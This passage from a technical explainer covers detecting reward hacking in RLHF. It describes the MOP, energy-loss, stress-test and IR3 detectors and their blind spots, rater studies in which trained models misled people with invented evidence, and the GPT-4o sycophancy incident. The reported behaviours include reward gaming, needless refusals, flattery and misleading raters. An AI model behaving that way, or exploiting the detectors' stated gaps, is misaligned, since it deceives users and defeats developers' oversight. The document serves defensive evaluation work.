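This distance is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between the components. Suppose the vector had only two uncorrelated components, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 among the reference model's answers. An answer 1 unit from the mean on only the first component would have a distance of 1, while an answer 0.5 units from the mean on only the second would have a distance of 5, despite its smaller Euclidean distance. When the researchers tried Euclidean distance, hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily.

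The next step converts each distance into a p-value, the probability that one of the reference model's answers would lie at least that far from the mean. The conversion assumes that the vectors are normally distributed, which means $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution. In the two-component example, the p-values are 0.61 and about 0.000004. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's answers with a p-value below 0.01.

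### How many outliers to expect without hacking

If the normal assumption holds, 1% of the reference model's own answers should have a p-value below 0.01, so a MOP of 1% is the baseline, not a sign of hacking. With 1,000 answers, chance alone would usually put it between about 0.4% and 1.6%. A policy that isn't hacking may have a higher MOP because its answers have improved.

The starting level can also be wrong. To make the vectors look more normally distributed, the researchers discard reference answers that lie far from the centre. This shrinks the estimated variance, so the remaining distances look larger. In the two-component example, discarding the most extreme 5% would reduce the variance estimates by 16% and raise the share of new reference answers flagged from 1% to 2.1%. A developer can avoid this by holding out some reference answers, measuring their distances, and setting the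 limit at the distance that 1% of them exceed.

MOP can miss a hack when the vector has many components. With 128 components, the squared distance averages 128 for normal answers, and about 1% of them exceed the limit of 168. A hack that shifts every answer by three standard deviations in a single direction adds only 9 to the average, so MOP would rise from 1% to just 4%. A test of that one direction would flag about two-thirds of the answers, but the developer would have to know which direction to test. The researchers also transform the vectors to make outliers stand out, which may reduce this loss of sensitivity.

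### Early stopping and the GPT-4 labels

The researchers trained four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO. When they used an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. The policies' GPT-4-judged win rate against the starting model fell late in training.

They then used MOP to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B against the ordinary reward model. On two sets of prompts, stopping early gave a higher win rate than either completing the run or training with a KL penalty. Unlike the penalty, which restricts the policy throughout training, early stopping doesn't restrict it before the outliers appear. Developers using this method still have to decide how large a rise in MOP should end the run.

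Policies trained against InfoRM had a lower MOP than those trained against other reward models. This is weak evidence that they hacked less, because the reward and the detector both came from InfoRM.

The researchers used GPT-4 to check whether the outliers were hacked answers. Its instructions described three kinds of hacking: severe repetition, excessive caution about a harmless request, and straying from the question. In plots covering four models and 15 datasets, the answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked lay much further from the mean than the others. But a fluent answer that recommends the wrong medicine fits none of the three descriptions, so GPT-4 would probably have labelled it normal. GPT-4 also judged the win rates, so any mistake it shares with the reward model could affect both results. The researchers do not report the sensitivity or false-alarm rate of the 0.01 limit.

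The detector's weakest assumption is that preference data contain everything needed to recognise a hack. InfoRM learns from the same comparisons as the reward model it monitors. If the raters did not check medical facts, accuracy does not help predict their choices, so compression removes information about it. A correct answer and a confidently wrong one can then have almost the same vector, so no distance measure will separate them.

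Developers who use MOP also have to train InfoRM, because the outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably match the hacked answers.

### Energy loss in the policy's final layer

Some of the same researchers had previously found a signal inside the policy. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) defines a layer's energy as the sum of the absolute values of its activations, and energy loss as the energy entering the layer minus the energy leaving it. Preference training generally increased this loss in the final layer, and the increase was larger for hacked answers than for normal ones. The pattern appeared in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B.

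The researchers explain it by proving that, under their assumptions, an excessive energy loss tends to make an answer less relevant to the prompt. This explanation would fit hacks that produce much the same text whatever the user asks, such as a stock refusal. The theory gives less reason to expect a large energy loss from flattery that refers closely to the user's question, because such flattery is more relevant to the prompt.

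Measuring energy loss takes little extra computation and no special reward model. But it also rises for normal answers, so a developer has to learn from healthy runs how much of an increase to expect before treating one as a warning. The labels again came from GPT-4, so this work does not independently confirm the results for MOP.

### Evaluator stress tests

A stress test checks where a score gain came from. The tester edits answers to change features that the evaluator may overrate, such as headings or length, while keeping the content the same. If the policy's score rose because its content improved, most of the gain should remain after the edits. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) applies this test to both conventional reinforcement learning agents and language models.

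One simple way to express the result is

$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{\text{policy's score after editing}-\text{reference model's score after editing}}{\text{policy's score}-\text{reference model's score}}$$

Suppose the reference model's answers average 2.0 points and the policy's average 5.0. After an editor removes praise, headings and repetition from both sets, the averages are 1.9 and 2.8. The gain has fallen from 3.0 points to 0.9, so 30% of it remains. Both sets need editing because editing can make any answer slightly worse, and editing only the policy's answers would understate the remaining gain.

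The test assumes that the editor can separate exploitable features from content. Numbered steps can make a recipe easier to follow, so removing them would lower the score by making the recipe worse, and the test could mistake a useful feature for an exploit. Missing a real exploit is more dangerous. If a policy earns reward by inventing confident medical claims, the editor will keep those claims as content, and the test will count the gain as real. The tester also has to know which features to edit. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's audits of reward models, which added one feature at a time, share this limitation.

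*RubricRobustness* does the opposite and deliberately damages the content by reversing statements, removing parts of an answer or adding irrelevant text. It then checks whether an AI grader lowers its score. The two kinds of test complement each other, because an evaluator is a poor source of reward if it lowers its score when headings disappear but not when a recommendation changes from "safe" to "unsafe".

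### The same accuracy figures for two different methods

Shihab and colleagues report that their detector had a precision of 78.4% and a sensitivity of 81.7% in conventional reinforcement learning. About 22 of every 100 alarms were therefore false, and the detector missed about 18 of every 100 episodes (attempts at a task) that involved reward hacking.

An earlier version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, gives the same two figures for a different method. That method combined six detectors, including one for abnormal patterns in the reward and one for unusual sequences of actions, but none of the six was a stress test. It is therefore unclear how much the stress tests contribute to the reported accuracy, so the figures are not good evidence for them.

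The researchers tested the six detectors on a fairly large set of 2,156 episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. Three experts labelled the episodes and agreed closely. However, the researchers chose the alarm thresholds using the same episodes they report results on. They used cross-validation, which limits the resulting bias but may not remove it. Precision would also differ where hacking is more or less common.

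A larger obstacle to using these detectors in preference fine-tuning is that two of the six compare the proxy reward with the true reward. One of them raises an alarm when the correlation between the two rewards falls more than 0.5 below its expected value. A simulated game can supply a true reward, such as whether the player finished the course, but preference fine-tuning has no such score. A developer who substitutes a held-out evaluator faces the problem of shared error again.

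### Reconstructing the reward from the policy's answers

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, try to work out what a trained policy is optimising by comparing its answers with the reference model's. For each prompt, they take one answer from the policy and four from the reference model, mix them, and train a network to pick out the policy's answer. The network gives each answer a score $R$, and the probability it assigns to answer $i$ is

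$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

The best possible scores are the logarithm of the probability ratio between the two models, plus a term that depends only on the prompt:

$$R(x,y) = \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

This is the implicit reward in DPO, apart from the multiplier $\beta$ and the extra term. In the earlier three-answer example, training made the third answer eight times as likely and the first a fifth as likely, so the network should score the third about 3.7 points above the first.

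A developer who has both models' probabilities could calculate this ratio directly. The advantage of a separate network is that it can be divided into parts. Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first one's internal activations as a sum of a few active features. The reward is then also a sum, with one contribution per feature:

$$\hat R(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c$$

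Here $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is in an answer, and $\omega_i$ is how much reward each unit of activity adds.

To find suspicious features, the researchers need a set of answers already known to be hacked. They calculate each feature's average contribution to the reward on those answers, subtract its average on ordinary answers, and divide by its usual standard deviation. They flag a feature if it raises the reward and the result is above 2. Suppose a refusal feature adds 1.1 points to hacked answers and 0.2 to ordinary ones, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its result is 3.0, so the method flags it. A feature for answering the question directly might add 2.0 points to hacked answers and 1.8 to ordinary ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its result is only 0.4, so the method doesn't flag it, even though it adds more reward to hacked answers than the refusal feature does.

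### How well the reconstruction detects known hacks

Beigi and colleagues first tested the reconstruction on policies trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the original and reconstructed rewards was 0.81 to 0.89. GPT-4 preferred new policies trained on the reconstructed rewards to the original policies in 46% to 49% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected from identical models.

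They then used the total contribution of the flagged features to distinguish hacked answers from normal ones. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen hacked answer scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Kind of hack | Proxy reward | Simple rule for that hack | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic overoptimisation | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
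| Padding | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Needless refusals | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The flagged features did best every time, although for padding a simple rule gave much of the improvement with far fewer resources. The paper's abstract also claims a precision above 90%, but the detection results don't include a threshold at which this was true. Precision averaged about 78% to 84% over all thresholds, so it could exceed 90% only at some thresholds.

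The features were easy to interpret. Of the 22 flagged for padding, eight concerned wordy elaboration, six restatement, five unnecessary caveats and three padding with lists. This breakdown is more useful to a developer than a rise in MOP, which shows that answers have become unusual but not how.

The method's main weakness is that it needs labelled examples of known hacks. Beigi and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 are enough, but acknowledge that needing them limits the method's use against unanticipated hacks. They report an overlap of only 8.5% for the padding features and 11.2% for the refusal features, so examples of one hack may not help much in finding another.

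The reconstruction also treats every difference between the two models as something the policy was rewarded for, but a software fault or random drift during training can also change the answers. A developer who trained the policy against a reward model already has the original reward and could look for suspicious features there. Reconstruction makes more sense for a DPO model, which has no separate reward model, or for an outside auditor who can only sample answers.

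### What each detector needs

| Detector | Access | Knowledge of hacks | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOP | Internal vectors of a specially trained reward model | None to calculate it | Train InfoRM once, then process each answer |
| Energy loss | Activations in the policy's final layer | None to calculate it | Very little |
| Stress test | The evaluator's scores | A list of features to edit | Edit, check and rescore answers |
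| IR3 | Sampled answers from both models | 100 to 500 hacked answers | Collect about 50,000 pairs of answers and train two networks |

MOP and energy loss take little enough compute to calculate at every checkpoint. IR3 is better suited to examining a finished model, since each new checkpoint would need new answers and a new reconstruction. Using 5,000 pairs instead of 50,000 lowered the reconstructed reward's correlation with the original from 0.89 to 0.79. A developer can run a stress test occasionally, editing a few hundred answers whenever another metric is concerning.

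The detectors would also give different results for the flattering answer that recommends the wrong medicine. MOP might miss it, because the reference model also writes compliments and confident recommendations. A stress test could show how much reward came from the compliment and the tidy layout, but would leave the wrong recommendation in place. IR3 could find a feature for unsupported confidence if the labelled examples included such answers. None of the detectors checks whether the recommendation is correct.

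### Testing detectors on unfamiliar hacks

MOP was not fitted to examples of hacking, so it has the best chance of catching something new. But its tests varied the prompts and language models much more than the kinds of hack. IR3 was tested on the same kinds of hack as its labelled examples. Each of the six detectors in Shihab and colleagues' earlier version targeted a predefined category, and three of the 15 environments were built to provoke particular hacks.

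All the detection results come from the teams that developed the methods. The closest thing to an outside test comes from Beigi and colleagues, who compared InfoRM with their own methods for reducing hacking. Training with InfoRM lowered the policy's refusal rate on harmless requests from 23.4% to 14.5%. This supports InfoRM as a reward model, but Beigi and colleagues did not test whether MOP detects hacking.

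A fairer test would leave out one kind of hack at a time during development. For example, a developer could choose the features and thresholds using padded answers and needless refusals, then measure sensitivity on flattering answers. The test set should also include answers from policies that have changed a lot without hacking the reward, such as one that has learned to give correct answers in a new format. An anomaly detector that flags those answers as often as the flattering ones is only detecting change, which KL already measures.

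## How far can human ratings serve as the final check?

A person can often check whether an answer is right, which none of these detectors does. But human ratings cost far more than automatic scores, and people make mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit.

A policy can exploit two kinds of error. The reward model may predict the raters' choices badly, or the raters may have preferred worse answers. New ratings of the policy's answers expose bad predictions, but they expose the original raters' mistakes only if the new raters don't repeat them.

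### Human comparisons of overoptimised summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gave an early and clear example of human ratings exposing overoptimisation. The OpenAI team trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They fitted a reward model to labellers' comparisons of summaries and trained policies against it using PPO with a KL penalty. To find out how far they could optimise against the reward model, they trained policies against an early version of it, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those by the posts' own writers.

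Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' preference for them fell further and further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

A policy trained against this reward model ended up 3.8 nats from the starting model with a penalty coefficient of 0.10, and 19 nats away with a coefficient of 0.05. One summary from the most extreme policy, at 250 nats, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". All eight published samples contain the misspelling "thoghtwise" or "thoght wise", so a count of recurring phrases would have caught this hack too.

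OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a post about the same work, adds that the best samples had about the same proxy reward as the 99th percentile of human-written summaries. A developer could use that level as a rough warning threshold, since the reward model was trained on few human-written summaries that score higher.

The labellers who rejected the overoptimised summaries belonged to the same workforce whose choices had trained the reward model. New raters were unnecessary because the labellers had never favoured such text; the reward model had wrongly predicted that they would.

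By contrast, in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labellers preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, partly because the researchers had asked them only to ensure accuracy. The model learned to copy. The researchers wanted something else, but the same labellers would have rated this as a success.

For the 2020 project, the team trained its labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The training and feedback made the ratings a better measure of what the researchers wanted, but did not correct mistakes that researchers and labellers shared.

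Developers also use human ratings to choose training settings. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), KL penalty coefficients of 0 and 2 both led to poor ratings, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Ratings used this way are no longer an independent check on the chosen model.

### How many comparisons a checkpoint needs

Suppose raters compare a new checkpoint's answers with those of an earlier one. If quality has not changed, the new checkpoint should win 50% of the time. The number of comparisons needed to detect a fall from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is about

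$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

The constant 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The formula gives about 1,700 comparisons per checkpoint for a fall from 50% to 47%, and about 620 for a fall from 50% to 45%.

With only 400 comparisons, a developer would detect the fall to 47% about a third of the time. A non-inferiority test with a three-point margin and the same error rates also takes about 1,700 comparisons if quality is unchanged.

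Comparing the two checkpoints directly takes fewer ratings than comparing each with a fixed set of human-written answers, the method Stiennon and colleagues used. With that method, both win rates contain random error, so each checkpoint needs about twice as many comparisons, unless using the same prompts for both cancels some of the noise.

At three minutes per comparison and $20 an hour, 1,700 comparisons take 85 hours and cost $1,700. That is affordable for a few checkpoints but not for hundreds. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that human evaluation is also too slow to provide a score during training.

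### How rater mistakes raise the cost

These figures assume that raters always pick the better answer. If a rater is right with probability $a$ and the new checkpoint's answer is really better in a share $w$ of comparisons, the observed win rate is

$$aw + (1-a)(1-w)$$

If raters are right 75% of the time, a true win rate of 47% will be observed as 48.5%. The drop below 50% then looks like 1.5 points instead of 3, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times the sample.

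A developer rarely knows how accurate the raters are but can measure how often two of them agree. If they make independent mistakes and are equally accurate, they agree with probability $A = a^2+(1-a)^2$, and their mistakes multiply the required sample by about

$$\frac{1}{(2a-1)^2} = \frac{1}{2A-1}$$

| Rater accuracy | Agreement between two raters | Comparisons to detect a fall to 47% | Comparisons to detect a fall to 45% |
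|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,700 | 620 |
| 90% | 82% | 2,700 | 960 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 6,900 | 2,500 |
| 65% | 54.5% | 19,000 | 6,900 |

An accuracy of 75% is realistic. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, labellers comparing two summaries from the same supervised 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. For two summaries from the model trained with human feedback, they agreed 60.4% of the time. By the formula, this drop in agreement doubles the number of comparisons needed, from 2.4 to 4.8 times the number for perfect raters. The 60.4% figure has a standard error of 5.9 points, but lower agreement makes sense because two good summaries are harder to rank than two mediocre ones. Human checks may therefore become more expensive as a policy improves.

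Taking the majority verdict of three raters on each pair increases accuracy from 75% to 84% if their mistakes are independent. Detecting a fall to 47% then takes about 3,600 pairs instead of 6,900, but the number of ratings rises from 6,900 to nearly 11,000. Unless good prompts are scarce, the money is better spent on single ratings of more pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that a majority of three labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one labeller, but they usually collected one label per pair so they could cover more pairs.

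### Repeated raters and prompts

Like the errors of similar AI judges, ratings from the same person are correlated, because a taste for brief or detailed answers affects everything that person rates. If each rater judges $m$ pairs and two judgements by the same rater have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ ratings are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose 20 raters judge 85 pairs each, for a total of 1,700. Even a correlation of 0.02 reduces them to about 630, which is enough to detect a fall to 45% but not to 47%. Reusing prompts has a similar effect. If the 1,700 pairs come from 170 prompts with ten pairs each, and judgements on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 900.

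A developer should therefore use many raters and prompts, with few judgements for each. The developer can calculate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole raters and whole prompts, because resampling single ratings would treat them as independent. Raters should also see the two answers in random order, without knowing which checkpoint produced each one.

Raters' standards can also change over a long project. Stiennon and colleagues tested for this by including comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. Raters' preferences between the two stayed roughly constant, so changing standards were unlikely to explain a change in the policy's win rate.

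### Random mistakes and shared preferences

Raters who often disagree about individual pairs can still give similar overall results. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the researchers rated the same 200 pairs and disagreed on 22% of them, but their ratings gave the policy similar win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%. An AI judge's ratings gave it 68.5%. The pairs came from checkpoints throughout training, so the result is evidence that the judge was accurate on average, but it does not show whether the judge became less accurate towards the end, when hacking is most likely.

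Similar win rates also don't rule out a bias that all the raters share. Suppose a policy's true win rate has fallen to 45%, but in 10% of comparisons its answer contains flattery that makes every rater prefer it. The observed win rate is 0.9 × 45% + 10% = 50.5%, which hides the decline. Collecting more ratings would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

### When raters approve more wrong answers

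*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could make wrong answers more convincing to people. It used two tasks with known correct answers, so that raters' approval could be measured separately from correctness.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model based on votes from the website now called LMArena. In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs and earned a reward when a program passed its two simplest tests. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

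The raters were 35 people with experience of reading and question answering for the first task and ten students who could program in Python for the second. For each task, they evaluated the models' answers to 250 questions from before and after RL, without knowing which model had written each answer. They had three minutes per question, or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

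| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which analyses the same results, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. A developer relying on human approval would still have seen a clear gain. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

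The raters used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RL, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they had not become careless. The increase in errors was also widespread, affecting 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the experiment.

Raters' comments suggested how the answers misled them. Before training, the model's arguments for a wrong answer were often inconsistent, and some switched sides halfway through. After training, they were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence. Incorrect programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, a program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first test.

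### How much of this result is due to ordinary RLHF?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later disputed the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. In the question-answering task, the reward model saw the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. The passages given to the policy were also cut so short that about 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they could not reproduce the effect.

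Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But the original experiment is now weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF leads models to do so.

The study is better evidence about human ratings as a guardrail metric. The bugs affected how the policies learned, but the raters still made real mistakes. If the critique is right, the question-answering policies were trained to sound right without access to the facts, which is a severe case of reward hacking. Careful, paid raters who had the passage in front of them still approved more of these policies' answers than before training.

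Other research also finds that fluent arguments can mislead people about facts. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz while a language model or a paid human tried to persuade them of a right or wrong answer. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high with truthful persuasion as with deceptive persuasion when the persuader was human, and about 4.6 times as high when it was the model. The experiment shows how far a rater's judgement can depend on the argument, but not that training creates this behaviour, because the model was told to persuade.

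### More time, expert raters and known answers

Time is the most obvious limit in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Raters had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The questions were answerable, since groups of three to five people with no time limit had produced the benchmark's correct answers. More time would probably have helped the raters, but the experiment did not test this. Unlike the raters, the people who set the correct answers had not first read a persuasive argument for the wrong one.

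Giving each rater 15 minutes would increase the cost fivefold. A developer can reserve these longer reviews for a small sample, then compare them with quick ratings of the same answers. If quick raters approve many answers that raters with more time reject, win rates based on quick ratings are unreliable for that kind of prompt.

Raters also need the means to check claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an AI grader with web access that looked for factual errors in answers. People who assessed the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. Researchers examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. When a human rating conflicts with an automatic check, the human rating is therefore not necessarily right.

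Experts can catch mistakes that general raters lack the knowledge to see. A pharmacist would notice a wrong medicine that most users would miss in a flattering, well-organised answer. Asking raters about specific faults also helps. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate accuracy, coverage and coherence separately, as well as overall quality. A summary containing any statement that was not in the original post could score at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy, however well it read.

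Specific questions can also reduce the number of ratings needed, because hacking may affect those ratings more. Suppose experts compare two checkpoints only on whether their answers agree with the user more than the facts justify. If the new checkpoint wins 35% of these comparisons instead of 50%, about 70 accurate judgements are enough to detect the difference.

Tasks with known answers allow a developer to test the raters as well as the policy. Let $c$ be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that raters approve, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

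$$\text{approval} = ct + (1-c)f$$

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct before and after training, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones throughout. If the approval rate for wrong answers, $f$, rises from 45% to 68%, total approval rises from 62.5% to 74%, although the policy is no more accurate. Measuring $f$ shows that the gain came entirely from raters approving more wrong answers.

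This test needs only a small sample when the effect is large. Detecting a rise in $f$ from 41% to 65%, as in Wen and colleagues' first experiment, takes about 50 wrong answers from each model. Detecting a rise from 41% to 51% takes about 300. The known-answer questions should look like the rest and be equally hard to check, because a policy may be accurate on easily verified questions and misleading on others. For the same reason, a low $f$ in arithmetic is weak evidence of a low $f$ in medical advice.

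### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had several kinds of human ratings before it released a flawed update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Some indicated a problem, but the ones OpenAI relied on did not.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, whose relative weights determine the models' behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

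OpenAI then reviewed the model in several ways before release. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In small A/B tests, users seemed to like the new model, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage patterns.

Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were partly about its tone and style, and nobody had explicitly listed sycophancy as something to test for. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but no evaluation that tracked sycophancy before release. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the model.

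The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

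### Why user approval was not an independent check

The A/B tests probably measured user approval accurately, but training had rewarded the same kind of approval. If users click thumbs-up partly because an answer is useful and partly because it agrees with them, the policy can raise approval by agreeing more. New users with the same tendency will then approve of the new model too.

This is the same problem as measuring proxy reward on new prompts. The people in the A/B test were different from those whose clicks had trained the model, but they answered the same question at the same moment in the conversation and had the same reasons to favour agreement. Asking people to choose between two answers is a different measurement, but it shares most of these features.

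If user approval falls after training that should have increased it, something has probably gone wrong. A rise is only weak evidence of improvement, because approval would increase whether the model became more useful or more flattering.

The case does not show how much of the harm came from the thumbs data, because OpenAI changed several things at once and said only that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. But there is separate evidence that users approve of sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 language models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user described manipulation or deception. Participants rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

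Those results are also a reason to be cautious about usage metrics. Repeat visits indicated satisfaction with Bing, but people might return to a chatbot because it always takes their side.

### What OpenAI changed and measured afterwards

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early testing phase for some users. In its first statement, it said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would put more emphasis on long-term user satisfaction.

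The first detailed measurements came with GPT-5 in August 2025. On a fixed set of prompts chosen to resemble real use, OpenAI gave the most recent GPT-4o model a sycophancy score of 0.145, where lower is better. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests, a random sample of the main model's answers showed 69% less sycophancy than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less for paying users.

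These reductions are large, and the second measurement used real conversations. But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the same scoring method produced the reported results, they share its errors, and the model could have learned to avoid only the kinds of agreement the score detects. The system card does not report a separate human evaluation of sycophancy that would show whether this happened.

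OpenAI then extended its evaluations to related behaviour. For an October 2025 update, it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in conversations with distressed users. By the release of GPT-5.1 the next month, it had added mental health and emotional reliance to the evaluations it runs before every release.

The GPT-5.1 system card also explains why OpenAI measures both fixed prompts and live traffic. OpenAI designs the fixed prompts to be close to the worst case, often by including long stretches of bad behaviour from earlier models. Live measurements show how common a problem is and can detect changes in how people use the model. A model could improve on one measure and get worse on the other. Using both did not prevent the complaints about GPT-5.1 that led to the first search for goblins.

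### Which ratings count as held out

Human ratings are a held-out check only if they can be free of the mistakes that went into the reward. That usually requires using different raters, asking a different question or collecting the ratings at a different time.

| Ratings | What differs from the reward data | What they can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New comparisons by the original raters | Only the answers | Answers that the reward model overrates but raters dislike | Repeat the raters' own mistakes |
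| Experts with time and references | People and question | Factual errors, flattery, bad advice | Expensive, and few experts are available |
| Users' immediate approval | Little, if approval is part of the reward | Answers that users dislike | Favours agreement and confidence |
| Users' later reports of what happened | Time and question | Advice that turned out badly | Slow, with few replies, and only possible after some users have the model |

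Replacing the raters helps only if the new ones know more or have different preferences. Swapping one group of hurried users for another changes very little, as the GPT-4o tests showed. Asking the same raters a different question can also help. For example, a user who enjoys a flattering answer may still report accurately that it ignored an obvious objection to their plan.

Users who rate an answer later can draw on evidence that did not exist when they read it. Someone who followed advice about a dispute with a friend may know a month later whether they are still friends. The follow-up question should be about that outcome, because a sycophantic model can also increase later satisfaction and trust.

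Such follow-ups need many users. Suppose 60% of the old model's users report that its advice worked out, and a developer wants to detect a fall to 57%. With the same error rates as before, this takes about 3,300 replies per model. If one user in 20 replies, the developer has to contact about 67,000 users per model. The people who reply may also differ from those who don't, particularly if the worst outcomes make people stop using the product.

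Before release, it is more practical to have a small group of experts who did not help produce the reward data answer specific questions about a few hundred blinded comparisons. OpenAI's testers came close to this in April 2025. They were different people from the users who supplied the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and they noticed something seemed off, but they had no agreed question about sycophancy to answer and no preset limit to compare their answers against.

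## How should alarm thresholds be set?

Before it saw the favourable A/B tests, OpenAI could have set a limit for how much concern from its testers should delay the launch. A stricter limit catches more hacked runs but interrupts more healthy ones. The best limit depends on how common hacking is and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### What an alarm means when hacking is rare

Suppose a detector catches 99% of hacked runs (its sensitivity) and flags 1.5% of healthy ones (its false-alarm rate). A developer applies it to 1,000 runs, a fifth of which are hacked.

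| | Hacked runs | Healthy runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 198 | 12 | 210 |
| No alarm | 2 | 788 | 790 |

The detector's precision is 198 real alarms out of 210, or 94%. If only ten of the 1,000 runs are hacked, the same detector catches 9.9 of them on average and raises 14.9 false alarms, so its precision is only 40%. In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pS}{pS+(1-p)F}$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that are hacked (the base rate), $S$ is the sensitivity and $F$ is the false-alarm rate. A precision measured on a test set in which half the runs are hacked therefore says little about ordinary training, where the share is probably lower. Developers rarely know their own base rate, so they should calculate precision for several plausible values.

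### The ROC curve

Most guardrail metrics are continuous, so a developer has to choose the threshold at which to raise an alarm. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. A threshold that is harder to reach moves the detector down the curve, with fewer true alarms and fewer false ones. A metric with no information about hacking gives a diagonal line, because at each threshold it flags equal shares of hacked and healthy runs.

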